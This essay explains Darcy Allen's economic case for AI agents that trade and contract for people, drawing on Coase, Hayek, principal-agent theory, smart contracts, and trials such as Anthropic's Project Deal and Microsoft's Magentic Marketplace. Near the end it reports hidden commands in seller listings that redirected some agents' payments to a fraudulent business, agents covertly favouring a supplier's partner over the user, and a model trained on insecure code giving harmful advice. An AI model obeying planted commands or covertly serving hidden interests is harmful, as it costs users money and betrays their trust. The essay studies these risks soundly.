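# Darcy W. E. Allen on AI agents as economic actors and contracting parties

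## Darcy Allen's work and the economics behind it

Darcy W. E. Allen is an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne. He mainly studies how new technologies change institutions, the rules and organisations that coordinate economic activity, such as firms, markets, contracts and governments. Much of his research concerns the blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party controls. He also writes about AI agents, software that plans and acts towards a goal for someone, including by searching, negotiating and buying. He thinks such agents can trade and make contracts for people. Most of the economics he relies on goes back to three essays from 1937, 1945 and 1960.

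### Career and aims

Allen earned his bachelor's degree and PhD at RMIT, where he is now an associate professor. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy director of the university's Blockchain Innovation Hub. Before that, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Darcy Allen*, he was a research fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, and edited its magazine. He has appeared eight times as an expert witness before parliamentary inquiries. On RMIT University's page *Darcy Allen*, he describes his work as building the ideas and institutions that let new technologies "expand freedom, innovation, and economic growth". This aim involves a value judgment, since Allen presumes that new technologies do good where institutions leave room for them. An economist who started from consumer protection would ask different questions about the same software.

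Allen writes much of his work with others, most often the RMIT economists Chris Berg, Sinclair Davidson and Jason Potts. RMIT University's page *Jason Potts* lists papers with Allen from 2016 onwards. The three also publish without him, and some of the ideas he uses first appeared in papers he did not co-write.

### Coase on why firms exist

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the deal. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, calls them fundamental costs of modern life. Besides paying the plumber, a household with a dripping tap might spend an evening making phone calls, compare two quotes, and take a morning off work to see whether the repair holds.

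Ronald Coase, a British economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1991, used these costs to explain why firms exist. He spent the academic year 1931–32 in the United States, where he toured Ford and General Motors. According to Open Banker, he arrived with a puzzle: textbooks held that markets coordinate production better than central planners do, yet a great deal of production took place inside single companies, under something that looked very like central planning. He wanted to know why independent contractors did not bid for each task.

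Coase answered in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that using a market has costs. For a company, these include searching for suppliers and negotiating contracts, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) adds coordinating the work and managing intellectual property. For example, a restaurant needs clean tablecloths. A laundry charges $400 a month, and the owner spends another $150 worth of time choosing the laundry, counting what comes back and arguing about stains. Washing the tablecloths on the premises costs $500, including supervision, which is less than the $550 total for the laundry, so the restaurant buys a washing machine. If the owner's $150 falls to $50, the laundry is cheaper at $450, so the restaurant sends the washing out and the firm becomes slightly smaller. Coase's general rule was that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the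 market.

Coase noted in the same essay that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of managing work inside the firm, so the effect on firm size depends on which falls further. A technology that makes trading cheaper therefore won't necessarily shrink firms. For example, software that finds a laundry in a second may also be good at running the restaurant's own washing rota.

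### Coase on bargaining

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Coase examined disputes between neighbours. One was *Sturges v Bridgman*, an English case of 1879. A doctor had built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen, and the confectioner's machinery disturbed him. The court found for the doctor. Coase argued that if the two could bargain without cost, the judgment would not determine whether the machinery ran.

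To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the machinery is worth £150 a year to the confectioner and the noise costs the doctor £100. If the doctor has a right to silence, the confectioner can offer £120 for permission to keep running the machinery, which leaves the doctor £20 better off and the confectioner £30 better off. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will pay at most £100 for quiet and the confectioner will refuse anything under £150, so the machinery still runs. The legal right determines whether the confectioner has to pay the doctor, but not how the kitchen is used.

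If bargaining costs £60 in lawyers and lost afternoons, the two neighbours will not make a deal, because they have only £50 to gain from it. If the doctor holds the right, the machinery stops, although both could have been better off with it running. Economists later called the case without bargaining costs the "Coase theorem", but Coase cared more about the case with them, because there the choice of legal rule, firm or regulator changes what people do. Even cheap bargaining needs clear rights at the outset and some honesty about what each side would accept. A doctor who holds out for £160, believing that the confectioner is bluffing, loses the deal for both of them.

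Bargaining gets harder as more people are involved. Two hundred households could jointly pay a noisy bar to close its garden at ten o'clock, but this almost never happens. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* attributes such missing bargains to transaction costs, because people cannot easily state exact terms and make a binding deal. Hopes for AI agents rest mainly on this part of Coase's argument.

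### Incomplete contracts

A successful bargain ends in a contract, but nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not say what happens in every case that may arise. For example, a couple hires a builder to put in a new kitchen for a fixed price. The builder lifts the floor and finds rotten joists, which the contract does not cover. Contracts are incomplete partly because people fail to foresee some events, and partly because writing a clause for every event they could foresee would cost more than it saved. Contracts also contain terms, such as "good workmanship", that a judge cannot easily check.

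So a good deal depends on who decides when something comes up that the contract doesn't cover. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this, in which owning something means having the right to decide about it in those cases. With the kitchen in pieces, the builder can demand a high price for the joists. People who fear this may spend less on the project in the first place, or may employ the builder instead of contracting for the work, which is another reason for firms to exist.

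Rinehart (2025) came to the subject of *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* through a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who imagined AI agents that negotiate with one another and consult their humans only when they need specific guidance. That arrangement works only if the agent recognizes when its instructions do not cover a case. Hadfield and Koh, who write on the economics of AI agents, regard the arrangement between a person and an AI agent as unavoidably incomplete, in that the instructions will not cover every case. For example, "Book me a cheap flight to Perth" leaves open whether saving $40 justifies a departure at three in the morning.

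### The principal-agent problem

Gaps matter more because whoever fills them may not want what the client wants. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, the agent who carries out a task may have different interests from the principal who assigned it, and usually knows more about what is going on.

Selling a house is a familiar example. An estate agent on a 2 per cent commission could get another $10,000 for the house by showing it for one more month. The seller would keep $9,800 of that, and the agent would get $200 for another month of weekend work. The agent therefore recommends accepting the existing offer, and the seller, who does not know the local market, cannot tell whether this is good advice. The seller can offer a steeper commission above a target price, get a second valuation or choose an agent with a reputation to lose, but each of these costs something. Michael Jensen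 and William Meckling, in a 1976 paper on the firm, defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both.

Delegating a negotiation to an agent lowers the transaction costs Coase described but adds agency costs, so it is worthwhile for the principal only when the saving exceeds the added costs. For example, a person saves no time if an assistant spares them an hour of haggling but then needs an hour of checking.

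Allen has worked with principal-agent theory before. In *Blockchain Governance*, Allen and Berg (2020) looked for lessons about running blockchains in the economics of corporate governance, which largely treats shareholders as principals and managers as their agents. Others have since applied the theory to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes it as one of the robust frameworks already available for governing systems that execute complex tasks with little human involvement. Stocker and Lehr also apply it to such systems, which businesses are rushing to use in customer service, human resources and supply chains. Obadia hopes AI agents will act as "faithful representatives" of their users. Under principal-agent theory, this always requires checks and incentives that someone has to pay for.

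### Hayek's knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, published "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945, during a long dispute over whether a central authority could run an economy. He argued that no single planner can gather the knowledge people act on, because it is scattered among millions of them, changes daily, and includes things they cannot put into words. Prices avoid this problem by letting people respond to events elsewhere without learning what those events were.

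Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind* gives an example from home energy. A family lets an AI system manage its electricity overnight and wakes to a charged car, a comfortable house and a lower bill. The power company could not have planned this, because it does not know that the family leaves early on Thursdays or that the grandmother feels the cold, and it cannot ask every customer every evening. If it charges more at six o'clock and less at midnight, each household can fit its own habits around the price. But the family then wonders what the system did and why. An AI agent can use local knowledge only if the family has passed it on, including what nobody has ever said aloud, so Hayek's knowledge problem reappears between the principal and the agent.

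Hayek's argument also leads economists in his tradition to prefer many AI agents, each working from what one person or firm knows, to one all-knowing mind. The Cosmos Institute's essay warns against imagining artificial general intelligence as such a mind, a mistake it calls the "central planner's fallacy".

### Blockchain as an institutional technology

Allen and his co-authors combine these ideas in the concept of an institutional technology, meaning one that changes how people coordinate rather than how they make things. Unlike a power loom, which makes cloth cheaper, the written contract and the limited company make it easier for strangers to work together. In Coase's terms, they alter the transaction costs that determine whether people use a market or a firm.

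Berg (2017), in *What Diplomacy in the Ancient Near East Can Tell Us About Blockchain*, defined a blockchain as a protocol for economic coordination between parties who may not trust each other. He found an early parallel in ancient Near Eastern diplomatic protocol, which also relied on a permanent record. Berg and his co-authors also compare blockchains to the joint-stock corporation, a comparison that a reviewer for the Independent Institute discusses. The joint-stock corporation was so good at raising capital and enforcing contracts that within a century it went from non-existent to universal among businesses above a certain size.

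Davidson, De Filippi and Potts (2018), in *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism*, describe a blockchain as a combination of peer-to-peer networks and cryptography that produces a time-stamped public ledger which nobody can alter afterwards. Its novelty lies in getting the participants to agree on what the ledger contains. Anyone can copy a digital coin, so somebody has to stop its owner from spending it twice. A bank does this by keeping the only authoritative list of balances. On a blockchain, many computers keep the same list and follow a common procedure for updating it. The list can also record property titles, identities or contracts.

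A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. In flight insurance, for example, the program could hold the insurer's money and pay the traveller if the airline's data show a delay of more than three hours. Nobody has to file a claim or argue about it, which removes much of the enforcement cost. But the contract is as incomplete as any other. If the programmer provided only for delays and the airline cancels the flight, the traveller gets nothing, and the program has no discretion to correct this absurd result.

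Berg, Davidson and Potts, in *Institutional Cryptoeconomics*, argue that the blockchain is more than another general purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity. Allen, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain and the evolution of institutional technologies*, applied this idea to innovation policy. Governments usually think of innovation as new products and processes, and support it with research grants and patents. If a technology can be used to build institutions, new ways of organising exchange also count as innovations, and rules about blockchains affect which of them people can try. The "evolution" in the title refers to the process in evolutionary economics in which people try out rival arrangements and copy the successful ones.

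In *Capitalism after Satoshi* (2020), which Allen did not co-write, Berg, Davidson and Potts expected blockchains to cut out hierarchies inside organisations, just as observers commonly expected them to cut out middlemen. Much twentieth-century regulation was meant to control the power of large hierarchical companies, so the three economists reasoned that the case for it would weaken as blockchains spread.

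Daniil Frolov, an economist at Volgograd State Technical University, rejects the theory behind such forecasts. In *Post-Institutional Theory of Blockchain* he argues that blockchain institutions will be hybrids of program code and ordinary law, and of automatic execution and arbitration. He considers the conclusions of Davidson, De Filippi and Potts refuted. That seems too strong, because a hybrid can still lower transaction costs, which is enough to make a blockchain an institutional technology. Frolov's objection is stronger against the expectation that the new form will replace the old ones. The Independent Institute's reviewer, extending the comparison with the corporation, predicted that within a few years no other form of organisation would be viable, but ordinary companies still run most large-scale commerce.

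From blockchains the group moved on to AI. Davidson (2024), in *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, did so alone, and Allen, Berg and Potts (2025), in *Institutional Acceleration*, put AI and blockchain in one cluster of technologies that change how people coordinate. The main works, with everyone who signed them, are these:

- 2016: *Blockchains and the boundaries of self-organized economies*, a chapter on the future of banking, by Allen, Trent MacDonald and Potts
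- 2017: *What Diplomacy in the Ancient Near East Can Tell Us About Blockchain*, by Berg
- 2018: *Blockchains and the economic institutions of capitalism*, by Davidson, Primavera De Filippi and Potts
- 2020: *Blockchain and the evolution of institutional technologies*, by Allen, Berg, Brendan Markey-Towler, Mikayla Novak and Potts
- 2020: *Blockchain Governance*, by Allen and Berg
- 2020: *The New Technologies of Freedom*, a book by Allen, Berg and Davidson
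- 2020: *Capitalism after Satoshi*, by Berg, Davidson and Potts
- 2024: *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, by Davidson
- 2025: *Institutional Acceleration*, a short book by Allen, Berg and Potts

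## The case for AI agents that trade and contract for people

Allen argues that AI agents can lower the cost of reaching a bargain, and that smart contracts can lower the cost of enforcing it. If both costs fall far enough, strangers can make deals that are now too small or too risky to be worthwhile.

In a keynote speech in Jakarta in November 2024, Allen said that AI and blockchains together create "autonomous economic agents that act on your behalf", using cryptocurrencies and smart contracts, according to RMIT's *We are on the cusp of a technology-driven ‘supertransition’*. The account below draws on that speech, *Institutional Acceleration*, a chapter about smart contracts and work his co-authors wrote without him. It does not draw on any paper by Allen about AI agents.

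### The supertransition

Allen and colleagues use the term "supertransition" for the joint effect of five digital technologies arriving together: AI, blockchain, quantum computing, cryptography and satellites in low-earth orbit. They argue that economists should study the five as one cluster, and that this cluster mainly affects coordination.

The argument for studying these technologies together depends on combinatorial innovation, the idea that new technologies mostly come from combining existing ones. Allen and colleagues' chapter on it falls between one on the separate directions of technological change and one on the institutions that result. Five technologies can be combined in 26 ways, ten of them pairs. Most of these combinations may be worthless, but an economist who studies each technology alone will miss the valuable ones.

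AI and blockchain together, for example, allow software to find a supplier and pay the bill. Banks open accounts for people and companies, not for software. But on a blockchain, a program can hold a cryptographic key, and holding the right key is enough to move the money. An analyst who saw AI only as a tool for prediction and blockchain only as a way to pay would not expect the two to combine in this way.

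Most of the technologies in the cluster bear on coordination because they affect the costs of trading. A satellite link lets a remote farmer reach buyers. Cryptography lets the farmer prove who sent an offer, a blockchain records who owns the grain, and AI can read forty replies in a language the farmer does not speak. Quantum computing fits less well, because chemists hope to use it to simulate molecules, which would help with production rather than trade. It could also undermine another technology in the cluster, since a large enough quantum computer could break the digital signatures that protect most blockchains.

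The three economists present the focus on coordination as a break with earlier technological revolutions. The telegraph doesn't fit this claim well, because it made no goods but after 1866 let a London merchant learn New York prices the same day. AI also now writes a great deal of software, which is production. Their claim works better as advice about what to study, since most forecasts about AI concern output and jobs, with little about how people find and trust each other.

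Allen and his co-authors expect AI agents to make the economy more open, global and complex, and to bring more computation and knowledge into it. Hayek's argument may help explain why. A family knows that its driveway is empty on weekdays from eight until four, but advertising it, answering strangers and collecting $6 a day takes more effort than the money is worth. If an agent did this work, a fact that only the family knew would begin to affect the price of parking. Allen also told his audience in Jakarta that entrepreneurs would be able to build global companies at much lower cost, but would face new competitors and more uncertainty. He expected laws and public services to fall further behind, and called for new ways of updating regulation.

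### Hyperbarter

Berg, Davidson and Potts had already described software that trades in *Beyond money*, a 2018 paper written without Allen. The paper linked cryptocurrencies and "machine mediated transactions" to an idea they named high-frequency hyperbarter, in which software swaps one asset directly for another, very fast.

Barter normally fails because each side must want what the other has. A dentist who wants bread has to find a baker who needs dental work. Money removes this difficulty and also shortens the price list. Without money, traders of 1,000 goods need 499,500 exchange rates, one for every pair; if one of the goods serves as money, 999 prices are enough. Software can track half a million exchange rates, which no person could do. *Money, dequity, and the barter economy of the future* (2019), a chapter in the same three economists' book *Understanding the Blockchain Economy*,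 therefore treats AI as one of the technologies that make barter practical. The dentist could keep her savings in a property fund and pay for lunch with a tiny share of it, which the café's software would convert into whatever the café preferred to hold.

People still have some reasons to hold money even when search is easy. The café still owes its rent in dollars, and each swap needs somebody on the other side. Most assets have few traders at any given moment, so sellers in a hurry get a poor price. They will tend to prefer whatever everyone else accepts, and an asset that people hold for that reason is money. *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, considers whether billions of AI agents would still need a shared medium of exchange and a central way of settling trades. Allen's position can hold either way, because an agent that pays in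 dollars still saves its user the search.

### Why generative AI might need blockchain

An agent that trades this quickly can also make mistakes quickly. Berg, Davidson and Potts addressed this problem in 2023 in *Institutions to constrain chaotic robots*, again without Allen. The robots are large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind most of today's agents, which may invent facts or misread what their users want. Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’* quotes the three as calling these models "too unpredictable" to control systems that need security, and they considered even letting them handle email a serious risk.

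Their remedy is to put a predictable program around the model without changing the model itself. The user writes down what the agent may and may not do, and a smart contract stores these rules where nobody can tamper with them. When the model proposes an action, the contract carries it out only if the rules allow it. Suppose a shop owner permits her agent to spend $300 a week with five named suppliers. If the agent tries to pay a fake $3,000 invoice, the contract blocks the payment. Her losses from the agent's mistakes are limited to $300 a week.

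The three prefer this to supervision by a regulator because anyone with power over others also has discretion and may use it badly. They point out that blockchains began as an attempt to do without such an authority. Each group of users could write its own rules on its own blockchain. AI and blockchains would also benefit each other, since AI would automate the work and the blockchain would supply the trust. The three therefore call language models the "killer app" for smart contracts, the use that finally makes people adopt them.

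The wrapper works well for limits that can be written as a number or a list, but it can't stop an agent from spending the permitted $300, with a permitted supplier, on the wrong thing. The argument is also stronger for rules in code than for blockchain, because a bank's company card with a spending limit would stop the fake invoice too. A blockchain is better when the two sides have no bank or platform they both trust, or when they fear that the platform will change the rules later. Such cases exist, but they are fewer than the word "needs" in the paper's subtitle implies.

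Businesses are trying both routes. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* lists Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon among the companies that have announced partnerships for shopping through agents, so many consumers may first use such agents with an ordinary card. On the other route, Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a University of Cambridge analysis, that autonomous software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved, which the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not foresee.

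### Smart contracts as private governance

Allen's contribution to the work on contracting is a 2023 chapter with Aaron Lane, *Smart Contracts as Private Governance Tools*. Private governance means rules that people make and enforce without relying on the state, such as a stock exchange's rulebook or an online marketplace's refund policy. Allen and Lane trace the promise of smart contracts to five characteristics. Smart contracts are digital from the start, do not depend on a particular machine, work across borders, resist censorship, and are composable, meaning that a programmer can build a new contract out of existing ones. Allen and Lane examine these characteristics in decentralised organisations, market infrastructure and dispute resolution. They conclude that smart contracts can make private rules cheaper, allow more experiments with them and give people more institutions to choose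 from, so that markets coordinate more of economic life.

The chapter's argument is about contracts in general, but it extends easily to AI agents. A blockchain checks whether a signature matches a key, regardless of whether a person or a program signed. Composability also helps, since an agent could assemble a deal from tested parts (a deposit, a deadline, a refund) instead of writing new code each time.

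A drawback of resistance to censorship is that nobody can stop a contract when it goes wrong. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger and return the money. They were probably right, but they used the discretion that Berg, Davidson and Potts hoped blockchains would make unnecessary.

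### Governing agents from within

Potts takes the preference for private rules furthest in *Governing Hyperobjects* (2025), which he wrote alone. He argues that AI's profound effects on the economy come from its use in agents, and that governments cannot regulate AI in the usual way. He borrows the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who coined it for things, such as global warming, that are so spread out in space and time that nobody can see them whole.

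Potts starts from how regulation works. A central bank, for example, compares inflation with a target and moves interest rates to close the gap. To do this, it needs a position outside the system it controls and a usable model of how that system behaves. Potts thinks AI allows neither, because it runs on countless machines, keeps changing, and already surrounds the people who would regulate it. He therefore wants rules that operate inside the system, through smart contracts and what he and Ellie Rennie call contribution systems, in which people and machines maintain shared digital infrastructure. He compares governing AI to diplomacy with a new kind of player.

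This may be true of AI as a worldwide phenomenon, but Potts concedes that any particular AI system in use is easy to locate, contain and regulate. A shopping agent is such a system, so a legislature could make its supplier refund unauthorised purchases without a model of AI as a whole, much as banks in many countries have to refund card fraud. The essay is also inconsistent about what an agent is. It describes a trained model as having knowledge but no agency until a human prompts it, but elsewhere describes AI as a non-human being with growing autonomy. The difference matters for contracts because under the first description the user makes the deal with the help of a tool, while the second raises the question of whether the software itself could be a party.

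### One purchase from start to finish

The texts support the case for AI agents much better for some parts of an exchange than for others, as a single purchase shows. Suppose Mei, who runs a bakery, needs 500 kilograms of flour before 5 a.m. every Monday, will pay at most $1.20 a kilogram, and leaves the buying to an AI agent.

| Step | What the agent does | What the smart contract does | Support |
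|---|---|---|---|
| Stating preferences | Turns Mei's wishes into requirements | Stores her limit of $600 a delivery | Berg, Davidson and Potts (2023) argue for the limit; the rest is an assumption |
| Search | Collects and compares offers from mills | Nothing | Berg, Davidson and Potts (2018) argue for it in swaps of digital assets; for flour it is an assumption |
| Bargaining | Offers twelve weeks of orders for a price of $1.05 | Blocks any commitment above the limit | Allen's speech assumes it |
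| Agreement | Signs with a cryptographic key | Records terms that neither side can alter alone | Allen and Lane argue for it, without reference to AI |
| Payment | Authorises $525 | Holds the money until delivery | Allen's speech asserts it; Allen and Lane argue for the contract's part |
| Enforcement | Reports a missing delivery | Pays the mill if the driver's scan is on time, and otherwise refunds Mei | Allen and Lane argue for it |

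There are thus arguments for the contract's half of the exchange, though most would apply equally if Mei did the shopping herself. For the agent's half, Allen and his co-authors largely assume that software can learn what Mei wants, compare mills and bargain in her interest, and they concentrate on what becomes possible if it can. Other economists have started to study the agents themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, examines agents that search, negotiate and transact directly, and when users will accept a worse decision in return for less effort.

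The contract's half also has a weak point at the last step, because a blockchain contains no information about flour and the program has to rely on outside data, in this case the driver's scan. If the sacks arrive on time but damp, the scan still releases the $525. Allen and Lane include dispute resolution among the uses of smart contracts, and the terms could hold back part of the price for three days while an arbitrator looks into complaints. But an arbitrator who charges $80 costs more than a few damp sacks are worth. Mei would do better with a clause that lets her leave the twelve-week deal after one bad delivery, though she or her agent would have to anticipate the problem before signing.

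## Whether agents make bargaining cheaper and delegation safe

Allen's argument holds only if agents cost less than the bargaining they replace and bargain on their users' behalf. Economists and lawyers question both conditions and also ask who must honour a deal made by software. Allen's framework suggests answers to most of these doubts, but the replies given for him here are inferred from it, not things he has said.

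### The net cost of a bargain

Obadia writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues this more fully in an essay he wrote in a personal capacity for the Cosmos Institute. He imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent quotes a high price for letting diesel fumes in, and the truck's agent works out whether a detour would be cheaper. If a neighbour in labour needs the same street, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. Nobody could hold such negotiations today, so a city either bans the trucks or lets them all through.

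Krier accepts that agents add costs for computing, privacy protection and setup, but he expects these to be small. A negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. He also accepts that enforcing a small deal can cost more than the deal is worth, so he suggests reputation systems and automated escrow, such as the smart contract that held Mei's payment until her flour arrived. He would still keep the courts, which are needed to collect from a trucking company that refuses to pay.

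People can still bluff when bargaining is easy. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners. Krier would have each owner privately enter the lowest payment she would accept. Software would then make the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for every owner. Krier thinks this makes honesty the best strategy, which is true for most owners but not for the one with the highest minimum. If the three would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, and all must agree, the common price is $20,000. The third owner can enter $24,000 and collect $4,000 more if the developer can afford it. If he can't, a good deal falls through. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive but requires someone with the power to collect the tax.

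Peyman Shahidi and his co-authors, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect cheaper search, bargaining and contracting. An agent's time costs only computing, so it can hold many negotiations at once, and could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. But they expect congestion too. When software writes tailored cover letters at almost no cost, people apply for far more jobs, and employers have more applications to read. Sellers may also respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Prices largely failed to converge after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had expected them to. The paper therefore leaves the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

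The economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan simulated the congestion. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, published on Strange Loop Canon, they report that agents improve matches by drawing out what people want, but that markets are still needed when everyone has an agent. According to the economist Lynne Kiesling's blog, Knowledge Problem, welfare in their simulation fell by 88 per cent when everybody used an agent. Adding a price recovered most of the gains.

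Allen's side has a good reply to that result, though this is again an inference. Congestion comes from the lack of a price, and software that can pay tiny sums makes it practical to charge one. An employer could charge 50 cents per application, which would deter an agent from sending a thousand. The employer would keep the fee, so it wouldn't be wasted as hours spent reading applications are. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents for visits, as Shahidi and his co-authors note. But a fee wouldn't stop sellers from hiding their prices.

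### A trade worth $30

In an invented example, Tom owns a cargo bike, and Ana, a stranger across town, wants to borrow it for a weekend. The loan would make them $30 better off in total, before transaction costs. Finding each other and agreeing on terms takes $25 worth of their time, and making sure the bike comes back undamaged costs another $15. These costs total $40, more than the gain, so Tom doesn't lend Ana the bike.

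| Arrangement | Search and bargaining | Enforcement | Checking and mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Ana do everything | $25 | $15 | $0 | Loss of $10, so no trade |
| Agents search and bargain | $3 | $15 | $0 | Gain of $12 |
| A smart contract also handles enforcement | $3 | $5 | $0 | Gain of $22 |
| Tom and Ana also check the agents and bear their mistakes | $3 | $5 | $25 | Loss of $3, so no trade |

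The last $25 might be $15 of time spent checking plus an average of $10 from a one-in-twenty chance of a $200 mistake. These are agency costs, and Kiesling argues on Knowledge Problem that they become the limit once trading itself is cheap.

Allen could reply that institutions can lower these costs too. His co-authors propose a spending limit in a smart contract. In the example, a limit of $60 would cut the average cost of mistakes from $10 to $3, so the trade would go ahead with a gain of $4. Checking also costs less per trade if Tom inspects his agent's rules once and then lends the bike every weekend. But the limit would not stop Tom's agent from lending the bike to someone who wrecks it.

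### Trials of agents that bargain

How much users lose to mistakes depends on how well agents bargain, which researchers have begun to measure. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its model Claude buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled in the company's chat system and closed deals without asking anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Afterwards, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

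The interviews come to less than four minutes of human time per deal, and few people could haggle that quickly themselves. But Anthropic had no comparison group of employees who did their own bargaining, so the trial does not measure how much time the agents saved. It also provides little evidence about enforcement, since colleagues who meet every day have good reason to hand over what they promised. The agents did make mistakes, such as buying one man the same snowboard he already owned.

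Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all 782 sales, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

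The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for Opus deals. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the price gap may not be the same size for cars or wages. The failure to notice is more worrying, because users will not stop using a poor agent that they think is doing well.

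In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, tested a simulated market of AI agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The researchers valued a completed order at twice its average price, or at nothing if it missed any requirement, and then subtracted what the customer paid. For example, if a plate of flautas averages $11, a customer who wants one with outdoor seating gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with a terrace, but loses $10 by paying the same at a restaurant without one.

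When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, customers' total gains came very close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains were lower when the agents had to search for themselves, although the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

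Part of the trouble was that every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This undercuts the hope that easier search will open up markets, since a wide search is useful only if the agent compares what it finds. Sellers would gain more from responding faster than from improving their food.

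Shared habits of this kind could also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents' mistakes cancel out in a large market if the mistakes are independent and unbiased, so prices still reflect what people want. If millions of agents run on a few models that share a bias, the mistakes add up, and prices no longer convey what people want in the way Hayek described.

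Allen might reply that marketplaces can change their rules. A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and then show them all at once, so speed no longer mattered. This would be a small example of the institutional evolution that Allen and his co-authors describe. The Microsoft simulation could not test such evolution, because neither the agents nor the market learned from experience. It also used models from 2025, and later ones may wait to compare offers before choosing one.

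Rules would have to deal with fraud as well. The researchers let some businesses invent awards and reviews, or hide commands to the agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks, but the hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all of their payments to the dishonest business. As in Anthropic's trial, how much people stood to lose by delegating depended heavily on which model they had.

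### Whose interests the agent serves

A capable agent may still work partly for someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims shape an agent's behaviour. Most users do not build their own agents and cannot see these influences. The temptation to influence agents may grow, because people who use them to shop do not see the adverts. Stocker and Lehr expect that companies may move their advertising money to the firms that develop AI.

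Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it at $425 and another at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's supplier has an arrangement with that seller. The user stays within budget and never learns of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law, which covers people who act for others. Software makes the breach easy to arrange, because companies give a model hidden instructions before the user types anything. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required its models to put such instructions ahead of the user's.

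Krier expects competition to solve this, since users will abandon disloyal agents once switching is almost effortless. Anthropic's trial is evidence against him, because people who cannot tell a good deal from a poor one have no reason to switch. Allen could add that a shared record would help them tell the difference, though this is an inference. If sellers posted signed offers on a blockchain, a rival program could check later whether a better offer had been available. The check would reveal the $425 offer if the seller had posted it, but not a private quote or a seller the agent never approached.

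A deal can also fail because both agents are completely loyal. Hadfield and Koh note that people can choose how stubborn to make their agents, and that a stubborn agent often gets more. Suppose a chair is worth $100 to the buyer and $80 to the seller, which leaves $20 to share. If each tells their agent to hold out for at least $15 of that, there is no sale. Stocker and Lehr fear an arms race in which people with more money and skill get better bots.

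Even if no third party interferes and nobody is greedy, the agent may still pursue the wrong goal. Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, and Hadfield and Koh see the reward as another incomplete contract. Nobody can be sure what the model is optimising. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then also suggested that a user with marriage troubles hire an assassin.

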